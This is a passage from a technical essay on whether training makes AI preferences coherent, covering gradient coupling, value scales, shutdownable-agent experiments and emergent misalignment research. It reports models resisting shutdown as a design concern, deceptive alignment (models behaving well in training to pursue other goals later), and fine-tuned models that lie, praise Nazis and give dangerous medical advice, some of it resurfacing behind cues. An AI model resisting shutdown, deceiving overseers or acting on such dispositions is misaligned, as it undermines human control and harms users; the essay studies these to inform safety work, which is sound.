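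Some experimental evidence fits this account. *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*, updated in October 2026, asked four language models to choose between a shorter and a longer run before shutdown, and measured how random their choices were on a scale from 0 (always the same) to 1 (a coin flip). After training on a conventional reward equal to a tenth of the task score, randomness fell in all four models, from 0.231 to 0.031 in Qwen3-14B. However, this reward scores both run lengths on one scale, and in the published example prompts the longer run allows a higher score. The models may have learned the reward's ranking, so the result does not show that training removes gaps that the reward leaves open.

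In his comments on the essay, Thornley replies that the agent itself has no reason to fill the gaps in its preferences. It can plan for any better outcome it foresees without changing its preferences, and if it doesn't foresee one, it never learns what it missed. Wentworth and Lorell had already suggested that a designer, evolution or gradient descent might do the optimizing instead. Thornley grants that this case is different, because a training algorithm can change an agent's preferences in response to losses the agent never notices. He wrote that gradient descent might be an obstacle to creating agents with incomplete preferences, and that he was still trying to work this out.

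He also gives a case in which filling the gap does not help. An agent chooses between A and B without knowing which of two equally likely situations it is in. In the first, choosing B would later let it get A+, an improvement on A. In the second, choosing A would later let it get B+, an improvement on B. If the agent chooses A with probability p, it misses the improvement with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is. A fixed preference between A and B helps only if one situation is more common. If the first situation comes up 60% of the time, always choosing B lowers the chance of missing the improvement to 40%, but the agent needs foresight to lower it further.

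Wentworth objects that real agents rarely know which trades are coming. This is a problem for an agent trying not to miss a later improvement, though Thornley answers that the agent can treat an uncertain future offer as a gamble and compare it with its other options. The objection is weaker in the original example, where the agent starts with A+, because the agent only has to remember that it gave up A+ in order to refuse A.

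Wentworth also objects that an agent following Petersen's rule picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as if it had a complete ranking that fits the plan. Petersen replies that the agent might choose differently the next time it faced the same options, which a strict ranking would not allow. In the A+ example, Wentworth is right about any single episode. An agent with the history rule either keeps A+, which fits a ranking of A+ over B, or swaps it for B and refuses A, which fits a ranking of B over A+ over A. But Petersen is right that the choice can vary between episodes, so an observer has to compare episodes to discover that the agent has no settled preference between A+ and B.

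Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suspects that the exploitation argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model an AI system's behavior rather than how it decides, though he does not develop the point. This is plausible for a model of one episode at a time, but a model that also has to predict choices across episodes would fail for an agent with a history rule.

### What favors each repair

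When both repairs earn 0, the reward does not favor either, so which one the network learns depends on its input and the rest of its training. It can learn a history rule only if its input shows the earlier offers. A language model's input usually includes the whole conversation so far, so it still contains the words about A+ when the trader offers A.

A network that sees the history may not learn to use it. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) trained a language model on a task that required keeping a running count of earlier events. Within the available training budget, reinforcement learning taught the model the local task but not the count. The paper calls this a preliminary check. The history rule in the A+ example is easier, since the model only has to find one earlier item in the text, but a rule that required tracking many items over a long episode might be harder to learn than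 a new ranking.

The variety of trades also matters. If every training episode offers B and then A, the network can earn 0 by refusing every second offer, without comparing any items. This shortcut fails if some episodes offer something better than A+ in exchange for B and reward the network for accepting it. Variety does not clearly favor one repair over the other, however. It makes a history rule more useful, because the same rule covers many combinations of items. With ten kinds of item, each in a better and a worse version, there are 190 pairs. The history rule needs only the 10 comparisons between versions of the same item, while a full ranking also orders the other 180 pairs. But a network that gave each item a single score would need only 20 numbers to produce that ranking.

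The effect of training on one-swap episodes depends on the reward. In the example, the grader does not rank B against A+ or A, so swapping A+ for B earns 0 in an episode of its own, and so does swapping B for A. If the reward instead gives each item a number, at least one of these swaps must lose reward, because together they lead from A+ down to A. A history rule cannot prevent that loss in an episode with no history, so training pushes the network to change its ranking.

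Suppose a grader gives a reward of 0.1 for every accepted swap in the one-swap episodes, because users like an assistant that gets things done, and keeps the original reward for the longer ones. A network with any of the three rankings refuses at least one of the swaps and misses the 0.1 whenever that swap is offered. A network that accepts both in fresh episodes, but refuses A after giving up A+, earns every 0.1 and also avoids the −1. These rewards therefore teach the network to trade from A+ down to A across episodes.

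### A prediction about memory

If a network's input contains only the item it holds and the current offer, it cannot follow a rule that depends on what happened earlier in the episode. An offer of A for B looks the same after a swap from A+ as it does at the start of a new session, so any change that reduces the loss within an episode must also reduce it across sessions. Training should therefore make these networks more consistent across episodes than networks whose input includes their history.

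The A+ example quantifies this prediction. Let a be the probability of accepting B in exchange for A+, and b the probability of then accepting A in exchange for B. The expected reward is −ab, so training lowers both probabilities, and because both start at 0.5, they stay equal under exact gradient updates. When the expected loss within an episode, ab, has fallen to 1%, each probability is 0.1. A network that cannot see its history behaves the same way when the two trades are offered in separate sessions, so the user ends up with A in 1% of cases. For a network that can see its history, the drop in b applies only after A+ has appeared. If training adjusts each situation separately, the network still accepts A in exchange for B with probability 0.5 in a fresh session, and the user ends up with A in 5% of cases.

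The network with a visible history still improves on the original 25%, because its first offer in each training episode looks the same as the offer in a fresh session. So a history rule can be only part of what such a network learns. The gap between 5% and 1% would shrink if learning to refuse A after giving up A+ also made the network less likely to accept A elsewhere. Whether that happens depends on how updates spread through the shared weights.

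The prediction holds only if the history is thoroughly hidden. Even a step number in the input would let the network distinguish the two cases, since training offers A only at the second step. If losses fall, the network may have become reluctant to swap anything rather than formed a ranking. Offering it A+ in exchange for B would help to show which has happened, since it should accept if it ranks A+ above B and refuse if it merely avoids swaps.

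In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) used a lack of memory to change an agent's underlying choices. They wanted agents with no preference about how long they run before shutdown, hoping such agents would not resist shutdown. Their agents collected coins in small grid worlds and could press a button to delay the end of a round. Each agent played the same world many times, and its reward in a round was multiplied by λ^(N − (i − 1)/k), where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is the number of times the agent had already chosen that run length, i is the round number and k is the number of available lengths.

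With two rounds, two run lengths and λ = 0.81, an agent that collects the most valuable coins available for each length earns 1 in the first round. In the second, it earns 0.90 if it repeats the length and 1.11 if it switches. An agent that remembers the first round can always switch, for a total of 2.11, without changing how it chooses in a fresh round. An agent that cannot tell the rounds apart earns 1.90 if it always chooses the same length and about 2.01 on average if it chooses each length with equal probability in every round, which is the best it can do. Thornley and colleagues found that their agents learned to vary their run length while still collecting coins effectively.

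The later experiments with language models applied the same kind of reward to answers generated in parallel, so no answer could depend on the others. On kinds of task not included in training, the randomness of the models' choices rose to between 0.65 and 0.88. The new disposition therefore appeared in separate sessions, as expected if the models could not rely on a history rule.

These results are the closest evidence for the prediction, but they do not test it. The reward compares one round with another, so the whole series counts as a single episode, and the agents learned to choose at random rather than to follow a ranking. Neither study trained a matching set of agents that could see earlier rounds. None of the works named so far has compared networks with and without a visible history to see which choose more consistently across new episodes.

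## How an update in one episode changes choices in another

An agent that learns to refuse A after giving up A+ may or may not also become less willing to accept A in a fresh session, depending on which weights the two situations share. *Gradient coupling* is the degree to which an update on one input changes the network's output on another.

### The coupling formula

Take an input x that offers two options, and let f(x) be the network's log-odds of choosing the first. Log-odds of 0 mean a coin flip, and log-odds of 1 mean a probability of 73%. Let ∇f(x) be a list with one number per weight, giving how fast f(x) rises when that weight increases. A training step on x shifts each weight in proportion to its number in this list. To find the effect on another input x′, multiply each weight's shift by the sensitivity of f(x′) to that weight, and add up the products:

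Δf(x′) ≈ −η K(x′, x) g(x), where K(x′, x) = ∇f(x′) · ∇f(x)

Here η is the step size, and g(x) is the slope of the training loss with respect to f(x), which determines how strongly and in which direction training changes the answer to x. K is the *neural tangent kernel*, the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. If no weight affects both answers, K is zero and the answer to x′ does not change. The two log-odds move in the same direction if K is positive and in opposite directions if it is negative.

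Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give a version for networks with many possible answers. The change in the log-probabilities at x′ is the product of the network's current probabilities at x′, the kernel, and the direction in which the loss pushes the answer to x. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, derives the same formula for reinforcement learning, where the reward for each sampled answer multiplies that answer's contribution. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the full formula has a term for every token. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) simplifies the analysis by using only the first token, which is enough when a model states its choice as a single letter.

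The formula is approximate because it ignores effects that grow with the square of the step size, and because the kernel changes as the weights change. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), the kernel stays nearly fixed in very wide networks trained with small steps. Ren and Sutherland need only a weaker assumption, that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable, and they checked it on a digit classifier and on language models.

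If an update in one episode changes the choice in another, an update in the second also changes the choice in the first, because the sum of products is the same in either order. Suppose 1% of episodes correct an inconsistent choice and the correction spreads to the other 99%. Updates from those other episodes then affect the corrected choice, and because they are far more common, they can strengthen the correction or undo it.

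### Sharing can lower or raise incoherence

The same reasoning gives the effect of training on incoherence. Let p be the probability that the network chooses A over B, q that it chooses B over C, and r that it chooses C over A. If it answers each question once, the chance of a cycle is

C = pqr + (1 − p)(1 − q)(1 − r)

All three probabilities depend on the weights θ, so C does too. *Gradient flow* is an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps, in which the weights always move in the direction that lowers the loss L fastest: dθ/dt = −∇L. By the chain rule, C then changes at the rate

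dC/dt = ∇C · dθ/dt = −∇C · ∇L

If the changes that reduce the loss also tend to reduce C, the product ∇C · ∇L is positive and incoherence falls. If the two gradients are at right angles, incoherence stays the same. If they point in opposing directions, incoherence rises while the reward improves. When no reward depends on the inconsistent choices, the loss does not determine which of these happens.

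The loss is an average over kinds of episode, so each kind contributes to dC/dt in proportion to how often it occurs. In the example where a developer rewards only politeness, every contribution comes through weights that affect both politeness and choice. Those contributions end when the network has nothing more to learn about politeness, because ∇L is then zero. Any cycles left at that point will stay unless random drift removes them. By contrast, a direct penalty keeps producing a gradient as long as the network sometimes makes the losing choice and sometimes avoids it.

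### Separate pairs and a value scale

Two very simple models show that an update's effect on other choices depends heavily on which parameters the choices share. One is a table with a separate entry for each pair of options, giving the log-odds of choosing one over the other. The other has a *value scale*, with one learned score per option, and the log-odds for a pair are the difference between the two options' scores.

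All the numbers start at 0, so both options in every choice are equally likely. In one episode, the network chooses A over B and receives a reward of 1. REINFORCE then updates the numbers with a step size of 1 along the gradient of that choice's log-probability, which has a slope of 0.5 at even odds. In the table, the entry for A against B rises to 0.5 and no other entry changes. On the value scale, A rises to +0.5 and B falls to −0.5.

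| Choice | Before | Separate pairs | Value scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 50% | 62% | 73% |
| A over C | 50% | 50% | 62% |
| C over B | 50% | 50% | 62% |
| D over E | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The network with a value scale now chooses A over C 62% of the time, although that pair never appeared in training. The kernel gives the same result. If the weights are the scores of A, B and C, the sensitivities are (1, −1, 0) for A against B and (1, 0, −1) for A against C. The dot product of these two lists is 1, and that of the A/B list with itself is 2, so the log-odds for A against C move half as far as those for A against B. In the table, no two pairs share a weight, so the dot product for two different pairs is zero.

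After this single step, the chance of a cycle among A, B and C is still 25% with separate pairs but falls to 21% with the value scale. With the value scale, the network's most frequent answers to each question already form a complete ranking of A over C over B.

A value scale can also prevent a network from learning a cycle that the reward favors. In the earlier example of three raters who disagree, a network with separate pairs learns the cycle, but a network with a value scale cannot. When its scores are equal, the reward for choosing A over B raises A's score by as much as the reward for choosing C over A lowers it, so the network keeps choosing at random until noise moves it toward a ranking.

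Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model, which gives each response to a prompt one score, can represent the majority preferences of a group of raters if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. They also show that, under a standard model of random rankings with at least three raters, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. Developers commonly fit a reward model to human comparisons, which removes any cycles in those comparisons before the language model receives a reward. A network can therefore learn a cycle from disagreement among raters only if their individual verdicts reach it without going through a reward model.

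### A cycle can disappear without a correction

A large network can represent both a value scale and exceptions to it. Suppose the log-odds of choosing one option over another are the difference between their scores on that scale plus a term specific to that pair. For options D, E and F, this term adds 0.3 in favor of D over E, E over F, and F over D. While the scores are all 0, the network makes each of these choices 57% of the time, so its majority choices form a cycle.

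Now suppose that none of these three pairs appears in training. Other episodes reward the network for choosing D over various options and for choosing other options over F. The resulting updates move the scores of D, E and F to 1, 0 and −1.

| Choice | Log-odds before | Probability before | Log-odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D over E | 0.3 | 57% | 1.3 | 79% |
| E over F | 0.3 | 57% | 1.3 | 79% |
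| F over D | 0.3 | 57% | −1.7 | 15% |

The network now ranks D over E over F. Training penalized the cycle indirectly, since no reward depended on it. The chance of a cycle in single answers falls from 27% to 13%. Nearly all of the remaining 13% is noise, because a network with the same scores and no pair terms would also produce cycles about 13% of the time.

Training has not changed the pair terms. If choices depended only on each option's score, the log-odds around any loop would add up to zero, but here they add up to 0.9 both before and after training. A tester who counts cycles would conclude that training removed the inconsistency, although a check for an exact fit to scores would find as much of it as before. If later training brings the three scores back to within 0.3 of one another, the cycle returns.

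A direct correction acts faster. Suppose an episode offers D and F, and the network receives a reward of 1 for choosing D. One step of size 1 raises the log-odds of D over F from −0.3 to 1.42. Two thirds of this change comes from the scores and one third from the pair term. The change in scores also raises the log-odds of D over E and of E over F from 0.3 to 0.87 each. After the step, all three log-odds fit the ranking D, E, F.

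But if the network has a second cycle among G, H and I, the correction doesn't change it, because those options share no number with D, E and F. A correction can affect unrelated cycles only through something that all the pair terms have in common. Suppose the network multiplies every pair term by a shared factor m, which starts at 1. Rewarding D over F, against the pair term, lowers m to 0.83 and weakens every cycle in the network, including the one among G, H and I. Rewarding D over E instead, in line with the pair term, raises m to 1.13 and strengthens them. Training on one cycle could therefore reduce exceptions to the value scale in general, but only if the network contains a factor like m and training opposes the exceptions more than it supports them.

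### A shared bias can spread inconsistency

Choices can also share a parameter that is unrelated to the options. Suppose the network adds a bonus b to the log-odds of whichever option a question lists second. The bonus and all scores start at 0. An episode offers "G or H" and rewards the network for choosing H. One step of size 1 raises H's score to 0.5, lowers G's to −0.5 and raises b to 0.5.

The scores of A, B and C have not changed. But in three new episodes that offer "A or B", "B or C" and "C or A", the network now picks the second option 62% of the time. Its most common answers are B over A, C over B and A over C, which form a cycle even though these options never appeared in training. If similar episodes raise b to 3, the network picks the second option 95% of the time, and the chance that single answers to the three questions form a cycle rises from 25% to 86%.

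A network with a clear ranking can also produce a majority cycle. If the scores of A, B and C are 1, 0 and −1, the same three questions lead to a cycle when b exceeds 1. A developer can prevent this by putting the correct answer first as often as second in training, so that the updates to b cancel. A tester can remove the effect of b from the measurement by asking each question in both orders and averaging the answers.

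Tomihari's analysis suggests how such a bias could spread through a language model. The last layer turns a list of features, which summarizes the text so far, into a score for each possible next token. One part of the kernel depends only on how similar these features are between two contexts. Tomihari proves that this part of an update from a rewarded answer favors the sampled token over all others in every context, provided that no two contexts have features pointing in opposing directions. The features do tend to point the same way. Their average similarity was 0.61 in the language model Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, and the lowest values were above zero, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

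A reward for answering "2" to one question can therefore make "2" a more likely answer to another. The rest of the kernel, which depends on how the features change, can counteract this. Tomihari wanted to explain why reinforcement learning makes a model's output less varied, and did not study the order of options. In an experiment with Pythia-2.8B, the distribution of the first token became steadily more concentrated during training.

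If this sharpening also applies to choices between options, its effect on coherence depends on the network's initial preferences. It removes cycles caused by noise but makes systematic cycles more likely to appear. For example, multiplying all log-odds by ten lowers the chance of a cycle from 13% to almost zero in a network with scores of 1, 0 and −1 and no exceptions. The same change raises the chance from 27% to 86% in the network with equal scores and the cycle among D, E and F.

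### Maze agents with a common scale

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a value scale. Brown and Young trained agents to find an object in a maze, then tested how the agents chose between two objects.

Each maze was an 8-by-8 grid that the agent saw as an image. Reaching the goal object gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, while every other step gave a reward of -0.1. Episodes in which the agent didn't reach the goal ended after 200 steps. The goal was black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring, which makes 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each. They then trained copies of each agent further on each of the eight red and black goals, making 96 more agents and 108 in total. Each stage of training lasted 3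 million steps and used the same kind of goal in every maze.

The tests added green objects and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 pairs. For each pair, Brown and Young ran every agent through 100 episodes and counted how often it reached each object first. The 108 agents had never seen two objects in one maze during training, so their reward had never depended on a choice between objects.

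Brown and Young measured coherence with Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players from the results of their games. Each object gets one score per agent, and the difference between two scores gives the probability that the agent chooses one object over the other. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs, then used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were correct for 89.73% of these pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

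This figure averages over a larger set of 298 agents. The additional 190 had trained with a second object in the maze that earned no reward, so their training involved a kind of choice. The figure also excludes pairs of objects whose shares differed by less than 10 percentage points. Cycles are most likely in near-ties, so excluding them makes the agents look more consistent. But a split of 55 to 45 in 100 episodes is only one standard error from even, so sampling noise probably accounts for some of the wrong predictions.

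The earlier formula for independent errors, p(1 − p), roughly converts accuracy on held-out pairs into a cycle rate. An accuracy of about 90% corresponds to a cycle rate of about 9%.

### How one goal changes the value of another

Brown and Young also built a model, called *latent policy gradients*, that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. It describes an object by a list φ of ten features, four colors and six shapes, with a 1 for each feature the object has. The object's value is

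V(φ) = φ · Sw

where w is a list of ten hidden numbers that change during training, and S is a fixed table of *saliencies*, which determine how strongly each hidden number affects the value of each feature. The model assumes that an agent reaches a lone goal with probability e^V/(1 + e^V). It simulates training as gradient ascent on this probability, plus a bonus with weight τ for remaining somewhat random. The simulated training moves w in only one direction, set by the goal's features, and the process stops when the goal's value reaches 1/τ.

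If w starts at zero and φ is the goal, the value of any other object φ′ after training is

V(φ′) = (1/τ) × (φ′ · Mφ) / (φ · Mφ), where M = SSᵀ

M has the same role as the neural tangent kernel, but it compares objects rather than inputs. The fraction gives the change in the other object's value as a share of the change in the goal's value, and it applies whatever the starting values were. In the table that Brown and Young fitted to their data, training on a red cross has these effects:

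| Object | Change in value, relative to the red cross |
|---|---|
| Red cross | 100% |
| Blue cross | 63% |
| Red ring | 25% |
| Black ring | −7% |

Shape matters more than color here, so the blue cross gains more than the red ring. The black ring loses value because M has a negative entry for cross and ring, so learning to pursue crosses makes the agent value rings less. Even this negative coupling keeps the agent's choices consistent, because it changes the ring's value in every comparison at once.

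The model has 57 fitted constants for all 298 agents. It predicted the preferred object in 79% of clear-cut comparisons using only each agent's training history, compared with 72% for a version that used only the last training stage. When Brown and Young fitted the constants only to agents with one training stage, the model still predicted the behavior of two-stage agents far better than a uniform guess.

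The experiments also show that agents keep preferences learned from earlier goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross kept a strong preference for blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less in the second stage. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red even more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. In the model, this happens because the red cross already has a high value at the start of the second stage, so training has little left to change. A correction late in training might have a similarly small effect on the network's values if other habits already produce the right choice.

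Brown and Young tested one type of network with 4.8 million weights, one training algorithm and one kind of task, and trained each agent with only one random seed. Their network was convolutional, meaning it scans an image with the same small filters everywhere. They attribute the stronger influence of shape to this design. The objects also suited the model, because each simply combined one color and one shape. The values of goals with a less regular structure may not add up so neatly.

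More importantly for cross-episode incoherence, no agent lost reward because its preferences conflicted. The results support the idea that choices in new situations can draw on a common value scale, even when the options were never compared in training. They don't show whether correcting an inconsistency in one place corrects others elsewhere. In terms of the mixed model, Brown and Young measured how much of the agents' behavior the scores explain, but did not train against the exceptions.

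### Coupling without coherence

Other research shows that updates can change a network's behavior far beyond the episodes that produced them, with no apparent tendency toward consistency. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) studied agents that learn to play Atari games by estimating the value of each action and taking the one with the highest estimate. A single update, computed from a small batch of experience, changed the preferred action in about 9% of all states in DoubleDQN agents and about 6% in R2D2 agents. When Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10% of states, the median guess was 1,000.

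Most of these changes did not improve the agents. Late in training on Pong, when performance had stopped rising, each update still changed about 5% of preferred actions. Churn was much lower in agents that stored a separate value for each state, and it dropped sharply when only a linear layer kept learning. Schaul and colleagues suggest that churn requires both a noisy learning process and a network in which each update can affect every state. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) isolates the role of this coupling between states by defining churn as the difference between the real network and a hypothetical one whose outputs change only for states in the batch.

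The amount of churn doesn't determine its effect on coherence. Suppose an agent has a perfect ranking, and an update independently reverses each of its pairwise choices with 9% probability. Its cycle rate rises from zero to 8%, and with many such updates it approaches the 25% expected from random choices. An update that instead shifts the agent's scores on a value scale can reverse just as many choices without creating any cycles.

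The Atari figures may also overstate the churn in current language models. An agent that always takes the highest-valued action can switch to a different one after a tiny change in its estimates, while a language model trained on the probabilities of its answers changes more smoothly. Schaul and colleagues expected less churn in agents that learn probabilities, though one preliminary result suggested that some of these agents also churn a lot. They found no large churn in a network trained to classify handwritten digits.

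In language models, coupling between episodes can be strong and useful. *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* tested the extreme case of training on a single mathematics problem. In this 2026 experiment, the share of test problems that the Qwen model solved at the first attempt rose by as much as 0.5. One problem can hardly teach that much mathematics, so the model may have learned something more general, such as how to present its answer. A lesson that applies to every episode can spread widely, but this result does not show that a lesson about consistency would.

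Ren and Sutherland traced such effects in supervised training, where a network learns to reproduce given answers. In their digit classifier, training on an image of a 4 also made the network more likely to label a similar-looking 9 as a 4. They then trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 questions with preferred answers and tracked the probabilities of many other responses. As training continued, the models became more likely to answer one training question with the answer to another. The questions were similar under the kernel even though their correct answers were different. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this explains some hallucinations, in which a model answers with material from an unrelated question.

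Ren and Sutherland also found that when training pushes down an answer that was already unlikely, most of the lost probability goes to the most likely answer, and other answers can lose probability too. They call this the *squeezing effect*. Suppose a network gives its most likely answer a probability of 90%, a consistent answer 8% and an inconsistent answer 2%, and training directly adjusts the three scores that determine these probabilities. One step of size 1 against the inconsistent answer lowers it to 0.3%, but also raises the most likely answer to 96% and lowers the consistent answer to under 4%.

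This cannot happen with only two possible answers, because lowering the probability of one must raise the probability of the other. But a language model asked to choose between A and B can also refuse, ask a question or recommend both. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) adds that the squeezing effect can spread through the kernel to other inputs. A penalty for an inconsistent answer in one episode could therefore strengthen an unrelated tendency in others. The effect should be weaker in reinforcement learning on a model's own answers, because the model rarely produces answers to which it assigns very low probability, and so is rarely penalized for them.

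## Why a network may learn one general rule or several context-specific ones

How far a correction spreads depends on which weights the episodes share, and training can change which ones they share. A network can learn weights that affect its choices in every episode, or weights that matter only when the input contains a *context cue*, a feature such as format or topic that distinguishes kinds of episode. An assistant that learns in chat to stop accepting a bad swap might then refuse it everywhere, or it might refuse it in chat but still accept it while writing code.

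### Episode boundaries and random bits

*Order Matters for Deceptive Alignment* (DavidW, 2023) is about models that behave well in training only so that they can pursue other goals later. One reader doubted that a model that learns to do the right thing within each episode would also do the right thing across episodes. A commenter on the essay replied that training gives no differential feedback on behavior across episodes, so there is no more reason to expect a network to develop circuits that respond to episode boundaries than circuits that respond to random bits in its input.

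Suppose every input contains a random bit z that is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and is unrelated to the reward. Let the log-odds of choosing A over B be a + cz. Training changes c in proportion to the average of z times the gradient with respect to the log-odds. If c starts at 0, that gradient is the same for both values of z, so the average is zero, c stays at 0, and the network's choices remain independent of z.

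If c starts at 2 in the same model, a is 0, and A and B earn the same reward, training does not push the log-odds in either direction on average. The network keeps choosing A 88% of the time when the bit is +1 and 12% of the time when it is −1. The reward neither creates nor removes this split. Training that doesn't reward consistency across episodes doesn't necessarily reward context-specific choices either.

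The comparison with a random bit also holds only for features that don't predict reward. In the earlier example of the agent that gave up A+, accepting A reduced reward only when A+ had appeared in the same episode, so the network could earn more reward by distinguishing a fresh session from a continuing one. Style was also a useful predictor in Dragonevskiy's two-author theorem.

### When a cue predicts reward

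Suppose a fifth of training episodes contain a cue, and the network earns a reward of 1 for choosing A in those episodes. In the other episodes, it earns 1 for choosing B. Its log-odds of choosing A are a without the cue and a + c with it, where a and c both start at 0.

On average, the first update of size 1 lowers a by 0.15 and raises c by 0.05. In both contexts, the network becomes less likely to choose A, even though A is the right choice when the cue appears. Over the first two dozen updates, the probability of A with the cue falls from 50% to about 24%. By then the network usually chooses B without the cue, so those episodes produce smaller updates, while the cued episodes keep raising c. The probability of A with the cue returns to 50% after about 60 updates, and with further training the network learns to choose A with the cue and B without it.

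In this model the network learns the general rule first and the exception later, because the uncued episodes are more common. A developer who stopped training early would therefore find only the general rule. If the cued episodes stopped after the network had learned the exception, reward would no longer support c, but c would not necessarily return to zero.

### The simplicity argument

When the reward favors neither one rule nor several, the network might learn whichever is simpler. Many policies can earn the same reward in training. If learning tends to find one with a short description, the network should learn a single rule for all contexts, because that has a shorter description than a separate rule for each. It would then make the same choices in every context.

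Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, make the idea of a short description precise for a list of answers, one for each context. A model's probability for the list is its probability for the first answer, times its probability for the second after learning the first, and so on. They define the *coherence* of the list as the logarithm of this joint probability. If the logarithm is in base 2, reversing its sign and rounding up gives the number of bits needed to write the list in an efficient code based on the model, so the most coherent list has the shortest description.

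Their example has two questions, which sauce to use on burgers and which to use for fries. A model gives a probability of 0.3 to mayonnaise for both and splits the remaining 0.7 equally among four combinations without mayonnaise. Mustard is therefore more likely than mayonnaise for burgers (0.35 against 0.3), and ketchup is more likely than mayonnaise for fries by the same margin. But mustard with ketchup has a joint probability of only 0.175 and takes 2.51 bits to encode, while mayonnaise for both takes 1.74, so the most coherent pair of answers contains neither of the individually likelier ones.

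Coherence in this sense measures how well answers fit together according to a model, which differs from having coherent preferences. The two are related because a ranking describes many choices compactly. The table shows how many bits are needed to describe every pairwise choice among 100 options in five contexts. The counts treat all policies of the same form as equally likely and omit the few bits needed to identify the form.

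| Form of the policy | Bits |
|---|---|
| A separate choice for each pair in each context | 24,750 |
| A separate ranking for each context | 2,624 |
| One ranking for all contexts | 525 |
| One ranking, reversed in one of the five contexts | 527 |

Simplicity is a strong reason to expect a ranking rather than 24,750 unrelated choices, but almost no reason to expect the same ranking everywhere, since reversing it when one cue is present adds only about two bits to the description. A handful of training examples would easily outweigh those two bits. If the general rule gives the rewarded answer in the cued context a probability of 1%, each such example takes 6.6 bits to describe under that rule, and an exception would save nearly all of them.

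The simplicity argument predicts that a network will learn a single rule across contexts, but that rule need not rank the options. It could be a short but incoherent rule, such as "always pick the second option".

The weakest step is the assumption that training finds short descriptions, which Qiu and colleagues do not prove for ordinary training. They prove that coherence limits how far a policy's accuracy on its training questions can differ from its accuracy in general. In the standard form of this bound, a policy that takes 100 bits to describe and is trained on 1,000 labeled examples stays within 19 percentage points of its training accuracy, with 95% confidence. For a 1,000-bit policy, the margin is 59 points. (The published formula subtracts a confidence term that the standard one adds, apparently a sign error.) The bound is a reason for developers to want a coherent policy, but it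 doesn't imply that gradient updates will produce one.

The proofs also assume that the order in which a model learns its examples does not matter. This is true of an ideal Bayesian reasoner, but Qiu and colleagues concede that it is at best an approximation for networks trained by gradient descent. Their optimality theorem supports using a pretrained model as the measure of simplicity. It concerns guarantees against extremely unlikely bad outcomes and requires a condition they call a strong assumption. They also conjecture, based on a heuristic argument rather than a proof, that maximizing coherence alone can be equivalent to fitting labeled examples with a penalty for complexity.

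Qiu and colleagues think that maximizing the coherence of a network's training answers directly by gradient descent is almost certainly intractable. Their algorithm instead repeatedly picks one question and replaces its answer with a new one, sampled given the current answers to all the others. It therefore compares answers across contexts, which a sum of separate episode rewards does not do. In the best of four setups, 40 rounds of this raised a small Llama model's accuracy on sets of 100 grade-school math problems from 25% to 36%. An earlier version sometimes collapsed into a narrow range of answers. The researchers suspect that it had moved toward answers that were highly coherent but wrong, and they made it more stable by drawing half of the new answers from the original model.

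### Narrow lessons that spread

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, provides direct evidence of how broadly a model applies what it learns. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in many other contexts. They fine-tuned a language model to write insecure Python code that users hadn't asked for, without warning them. Afterwards, it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, reports that experts surveyed before the result was published found it highly unexpected.

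Two control experiments suggest what the model had learned. One group of models trained on secure code, and another trained on the same insecure code but with requests that gave a legitimate reason for it, such as a class on security. Neither group became broadly misaligned on the standard test questions. Betley and colleagues proposed that insecure code implies bad intentions only when nobody has asked for it. On this view, the training changed the general character that the model adopts as an assistant, which affected all its conversations.

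In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues showed that this change can be very compact. They produced the effect in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights by training only rank-1 adapters in nine of its layers. A *rank-1 adapter* changes a table of weights by adding the product of two lists of numbers. For a table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, that means training 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

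This fits the simplicity argument, since a broad change in behavior had a short description, but it doesn't show that a change confined to code would need a longer one. A rank-1 adapter adds a fixed pattern to a layer's output, in proportion to how strongly another pattern is present in the input. If that input pattern appeared only in coding tasks, an adapter with the same number of weights would change behavior only in those tasks.

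### Lessons that stay behind a cue

A model can also apply a broad lesson only to inputs that resemble its training examples. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested three remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing harmless examples into the training data, training on harmless examples afterwards, and adding an instruction during training that made the bad behavior seem acceptable. All three reduced or removed misalignment on a standard set of eight open-ended questions, but some of the misalignment returned when the questions or instructions were changed to resemble the training data.

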